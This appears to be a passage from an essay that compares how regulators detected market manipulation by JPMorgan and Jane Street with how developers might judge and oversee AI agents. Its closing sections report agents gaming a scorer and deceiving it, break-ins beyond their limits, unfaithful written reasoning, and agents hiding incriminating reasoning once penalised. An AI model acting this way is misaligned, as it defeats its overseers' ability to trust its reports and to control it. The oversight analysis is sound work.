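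From September 2010, JPMorgan set the first price at about the maximum and the second at −$30, which meant it would pay the operator to take the extra power. Suppose a plant offers its first 90 megawatt-hours at $90 each and another 130 at −$30. The whole offer costs $8,100 − $3,900 = $4,200, or about $19 per megawatt-hour. If the market price is $32, the offer looks cheap and the software accepts it.

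On the day itself, JPMorgan offered the extra power at slightly more than the current price, so the software usually kept the plant at its minimum. The operator then owed the full $8,100 for electricity that had cost about $4,050 to make. A quirk in the uplift formula also let JPMorgan keep the market revenue for the same electricity, another $2,880 in this example.

On 22 September 2010, one unit earned $71,962 from the market and spent $106,567 on fuel and other costs. It also received $159,987 in uplift, which turned a loss of $34,605 into a profit of $125,382. The next month, the traders gave executives a forecast of $1.5 billion to $2 billion in profits by 2018 if the method kept working at all the California plants.

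The grid operator first identified the bidding in January 2011, according to California ISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013). Its market monitor called JPMorgan in March and April to ask why it had made the bids. The traders said they wanted the operator to choose the plants and wanted to respond to prices on the day, but they did not mention uplift. When the monitor asked for the spreadsheets they used to judge profitability, the company sent accounting reports that the traders didn't use. The trading desk's daily estimates arrived in October.

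Without waiting for them, the operator asked FERC on 25 March 2011 for a rule change to block the bids, and FERC agreed. JPMorgan then changed its bidding, and from April it offered power cheaply for the last hours of one day and at $999 for the first two hours of the next, when the market price was about $12. The software planned one day at a time and allowed for the time a plant needs to shut down, so it kept the plants running past midnight at $999.

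For nine days that April, JPMorgan also sold the operator a low-priced reserve service that a plant can provide only at fairly high output. It then priced the plants' electricity so high that the software lowered their output. The operator's staff had to order the output back up by hand, and the operator paid $999 for the power.

In 2012 the traders used plants that had to run for at least 24 hours once started. They made low offers for the last three hours of one day and high offers for the next, and the operator often paid twice the estimated cost for the remaining 21 hours.

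FERC counted 12 strategies in California and the Midwest, ten of which began after its staff had started investigating. The two grid operators asked for five rule changes in 2011 and 2012, and FERC approved them all, effective from the filing date or another early date. All the strategies made an operator pay the plant's own price when the market price was lower, and each change closed only one method of doing this.

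A rule aimed at that common feature did better. It let the California operator pay the market rate instead of the owner's price when it needed a particular plant to keep the grid reliable and the owner could exploit that need. The operator estimates that the rule avoided $227 million of excess costs in 2012, nearly all of it from JPMorgan's plants. The operator published this estimate on the day it declared success, but the principle is sound. A regulator that understands why several tricks are profitable can remove the profit without having to predict the next trick.

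In July 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and return $125 million. The bank admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied a violation. Because it settled, no court tested FERC's reading of the law. Except for a claim about a false minimum running time in the Midwest, the case depended on the broad ban. FERC's best evidence was that the bids made no sense without uplift. From September to March, the first two units lost $7.6 million at market prices and received $34.6 million in uplift.

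### Jane Street and the Bank Nifty index

Jane Street is a US firm that trades with its own money. The dispute concerns the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares, and options on it that expire on a fixed day. On 17 January 2024, an expiry day, trading in those options was equivalent to 353 times the trading in the shares. A trader who can move the share prices a little can therefore affect the far larger options market.

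The first warning came from outside India in April 2024, when press reports of a US lawsuit revealed that Jane Street was accusing a rival of using its secret strategy for Indian options. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, began to look at Jane Street's trades, and in July it asked the National Stock Exchange of India to examine them. This timeline comes from SEBI's order, which the exchange published in *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025).

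The exchange reported in November. In December SEBI noticed abnormal volatility on expiry days and set up a new team, which concluded on 4 February 2025 that Jane Street appeared to be breaking the rules against fraudulent and unfair trading. Two days later the exchange sent the firm a caution letter telling it to avoid very large positions and certain trading patterns. The firm promised to follow the regulations, according to The Week's *Sebi bans Jane Street entities for alleged expiry-day index manipulation* (2025), but SEBI says it traded manipulatively again that May.

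On 3 July 2025 SEBI barred the firm from the Indian market and ordered the seizure of 48.4 billion rupees. Fortune (2025) put the amount at $570 million, and the firm's trading gains in India at $4.3 billion over more than two years.

SEBI's main example is 17 January 2024. That morning Jane Street bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth of the bank shares and their futures, far more than any other net buyer. At the same time it built an options position that would gain if the index fell, equivalent to selling 321 billion rupees' worth of the index. In the afternoon it sold almost all the shares and futures. It lost money on them but made 7.3 billion rupees on Bank Nifty options that day. SEBI alleges that the buying held the index up so that the firm could get its options at good prices, and that the selling then pushed the index down.

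Jane Street told its staff that this was "basic index arbitrage trading", according to ThePrint's *US trading firm Jane Street to contest India ban*. Arbitrage means buying something where its price is lower and selling it where its price is higher. Suppose share prices imply an index level of 46,500, while option prices imply 46,600. A trader can buy the shares, sell the index through options, and keep the 100-point difference whichever way the market moves. One side of such a trade normally loses money while the other gains. Checking whether the trades lose money by themselves, which worked so well against JPMorgan, therefore can't settle this case.

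The sizes are harder for the firm to explain. In a pure arbitrage the two sides match, but Jane Street's options position was more than seven times its holding of shares and futures. A 1 per cent fall in the index would have made the firm about 3.2 billion rupees on its options and lost it 0.4 billion on its shares and futures. Most of the position was therefore a bet on a fall, and arbitrage describes only a small part of what the firm did that day. Such a bet is legal in itself, and a firm might sell overpriced options and hedge only as much as the smaller share market allows.

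Some of SEBI's evidence is weaker than it looks. SEBI measured the firm's effect on prices by adding up the differences between the price of each of the firm's trades and the last traded price before it. By this measure, Jane Street's share purchases pushed the index up by 49,048 points that morning, more than the index's entire value, and everyone else's trades pushed it down by 49,194. Anyone who buys impatiently will get a large positive figure, because prices keep falling back between purchases. The figure is evidence that the firm bought aggressively, but a trader in a hurry to hedge would do that too.

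SEBI also chose most of its 18 days from Jane Street's 30 most profitable. Even if the firm had no effect on prices, its best days would be those when the index happened to move in its favour. SEBI emphasises that profits are not evidence of illegality and that its findings rest on the trading patterns. A comparison with all expiry days, including the unprofitable ones, would still be more convincing.

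Kochuveedan (2026), in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, reports that Jane Street's lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI, that two earlier reports had found no evidence of manipulation. One came from the exchange and the other from SEBI's own surveillance department in December 2024. Both covered January 2023 to April 2024, which includes SEBI's main example. If the firm describes the reports correctly, officials with access to much the same trades reached opposite conclusions within about three months.

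People in the industry also disagree. *Traders hedge on Jane Street manipulation claims* found that market-makers tended to side with SEBI and bankers with Jane Street, though most wanted more facts.

Jane Street deposited the money and SEBI lifted the trading bar, but the firm had not resumed trading in India by early October 2026 (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). Jane Street argues that the bank shares rose or fell regardless of its trading, and sometimes rose when it sold. It has asked for full order records, including who was on the other side of its trades, but SEBI called the amount of data "absurd" (VCCircle, *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data*, 2026). On 21 October the tribunal heard the last arguments about access to the records and reserved its decision (Business Standard, *Jane Street appeal*,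 2026). SEBI said the matter was still under investigation, so there is no final finding more than two years after the first warning.

The caution letter is a useful option between a broad ban and a specific rule. Jane Street may or may not have been able to tell in January 2024 which kinds of trading the exchange objected to, but it knew by May 2025. A letter takes days to write and leaves honest firms free to keep trading.

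### How long each stage took

The table below divides the delay in eight market cases into stages. "Action" means the first public charge, penalty, ban or similar step by an authority.

| Scheme | Start | Start to first warning | Warning to recognition | Recognition to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq's missing odd eighths | Mid-1960s or earlier | Over 20 years, to June 1990 | 4 years, to May 1994 | About 2 years, to 1996 |
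| Option backdating | 1994 or earlier | At least 3 years, to 1997 | 8 years, to 2005 | A year or more |
| Mutual fund market timing | 1998 or earlier | Unknown; warnings by 1998 | Up to 5 years, to summer 2003 | At most a few months, to September 2003 |
| LIBOR (Barclays) | 2005 or earlier | At least 3 years, to May 2008 | Unknown | Unknown; June 2012 was 4 years after the warning |
| Sarao's spoofing | June 2009 | 9 months, to March 2010 | Up to 4 years, to May 2014 | 11 months, to April 2015 |
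| JPMorgan's bidding | September 2010 | 4 months, to January 2011 | 2 months, to March 2011 | 28 months to the penalty; weeks to the first rule change |
| Coscia's spoofing | August 2011 | Under 10 weeks | Under 10 weeks in total, by October 2011 | 21 months, to July 2013 |
| Jane Street (disputed) | January 2024 or earlier | At least 3 months, to April 2024 | 10 months, to February 2025 | 5 months, to July 2025 |

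Some of these dates involve judgement. The NASD's committee knew about the Nasdaq convention in June 1990 and could have acted, so one could date recognition to then and count the next four years as inaction.

In several cases, a warning existed for years before anyone with power understood or accepted it. JPMorgan's bidding is an exception, probably because the grid operator was paying the bills itself and could see them rise. Coscia's case was quick because the exchange already had a tool that could identify the pattern.

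The table includes only schemes that somebody found, so typical delays are probably longer. It also can't show whether detection is improving. Suppose authorities find half of all schemes after one year and the other half after ten. Someone who looks at schemes that began three years ago will see only the half found quickly and calculate an average delay of one year, instead of the true five and a half. The short delays in the Jane Street row may partly reflect this bias.

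### Standards for judging a new AI strategy

Developers usually judge their own AI agents' behaviour. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff decided to let the agents on the message board carry on. Anthropic at first largely excused its models' break-ins, then withdrew that judgement. Neither company had an outside body like FERC to make the decision.

One possible standard is the developer's behaviour specification, which sets out how its models should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. It is published before the event and can combine broad principles with specific prohibitions, as market law does. But the developer writes and interprets the specification, and may lose money if its model is found to have violated it. The NASD had a similar conflict of interest when dealers dominated its committees.

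The user's intent is another standard, and often the natural one. An agent that deletes files the user wanted to keep has done wrong even if no general rule protects those files. But many instructions are too vague to show what the user intended, and some users benefit from misconduct that harms other people. A user's approval should therefore excuse an agent only when the user is the one harmed.

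A standard based on harm would protect outsiders, and a judge could apply it without knowing what the agent was thinking. But its results would depend partly on luck. In October 2010 JPMorgan set up bids that would have earned about $2.5 million in uplift from the Midwestern grid operator for $123,000 worth of gas, but one of the operator's staff manually stopped the scheme. In February 2011 another JPMorgan strategy failed and lost $139,000. If FERC had judged only by harm, it would have ignored both attempts, although they revealed as much about the traders' methods as the successful ones.

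These standards suit different decisions. Whether to pause an agent should depend on the likely harm, because a pause does little damage and the evidence will be incomplete. The specification and the user's instructions are better for judging afterwards whether the agent did wrong, as long as someone other than the developer can review the verdict.

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes an arrangement of this kind for finance. Controls beside each model would react within milliseconds, and each firm would enforce its own policies across its models. Regulators would run agents that look for patterns across many firms, and independent auditors would check the whole system. The paper offers a design and an illustrative case about spoofing, so there is no record yet of how the system works in practice. Its regulatory layer would have suited the Hugging Face break-in,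 where two companies each held half the evidence. But regulators' agents could share the blind spots of the agents they watch, particularly if both run on the same model.

### Replays, written reasoning and penalties

A developer can test innocent explanations for an agent's behaviour more directly than FERC can, because the developer can often restart the agent from a saved point and change one thing.

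Suppose an agent has been leaving notes in a shared folder, and the innocent explanation is that it writes them for its own use. The developer can rerun the task 100 times with a private folder also available. The explanation looks plausible if the agent puts its notes in the private folder in most runs, but fails if it keeps using the shared one and asks other agents for help there.

One replay is not enough, because an agent may act differently each time, as Anthropic's internal research model did. Replays are also less reliable when the agent used outside websites that have since changed, or when it can tell it is being tested.

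Written reasoning can help establish intent. In January 2011 an internal JPMorgan presentation described the uplift payments as the product of a new strategy, but the traders did not mention the payments in their answers to the market monitor that spring. The presentation is more useful to investigators. An agent's reasoning is in some ways more like the presentation, because the agent writes it while working rather than in reply to an investigator.

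But an agent's written reasoning may be unfaithful: it may not reflect what produced the behaviour. With Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's replays were better evidence of the cause than the model's written belief that it was in a simulation. Developers who penalise agents for what they write can also expect the reasoning to become less informative, because an agent may learn to leave out the incriminating part and behave as before.

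Penalties also affect firms and AI models differently. A firm that gains $125 million from a scheme, and pays $410 million if caught, should expect to lose money once the chance of being caught exceeds about 30 per cent. People at the firm can make that calculation and stop. An AI model has no money to lose, so a fine changes its behaviour only if the developer responds by retraining or restricting it. A fine can still be worthwhile, because the developer controls the model's training and restrictions.

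Agents do react to the prospect of failing a test, but not always as a regulator would want. For example, OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the scorer.

### When the finding becomes a rule

In India, SEBI acted in September 2026 against two related entities that it suspected of using futures trades to distort the prices of smaller shares and profit from options on them. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) called this a repeat of the Jane Street pattern. The tribunal has not decided whether Jane Street's trading was illegal, but SEBI already had a description of the pattern to work from.

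People and agents tend to change their strategies once they know what a detector looks for, so alerts may drop after a new rule only because the behaviour has changed form. JPMorgan, for example, changed its bidding within weeks. After each new rule, developers should therefore have someone read a fresh sample of trajectories selected without using that rule.

They should also look for the equivalent of the uplift payment, whatever makes a whole family of strategies worthwhile. For OpenAI's agents, this was a passing score on tasks that many of them could not complete honestly. A rule against message boards would have blocked one way of pursuing that score. If the agents could have received credit for correctly reporting that a task was impossible, many of them would have had much less reason to look for another way.
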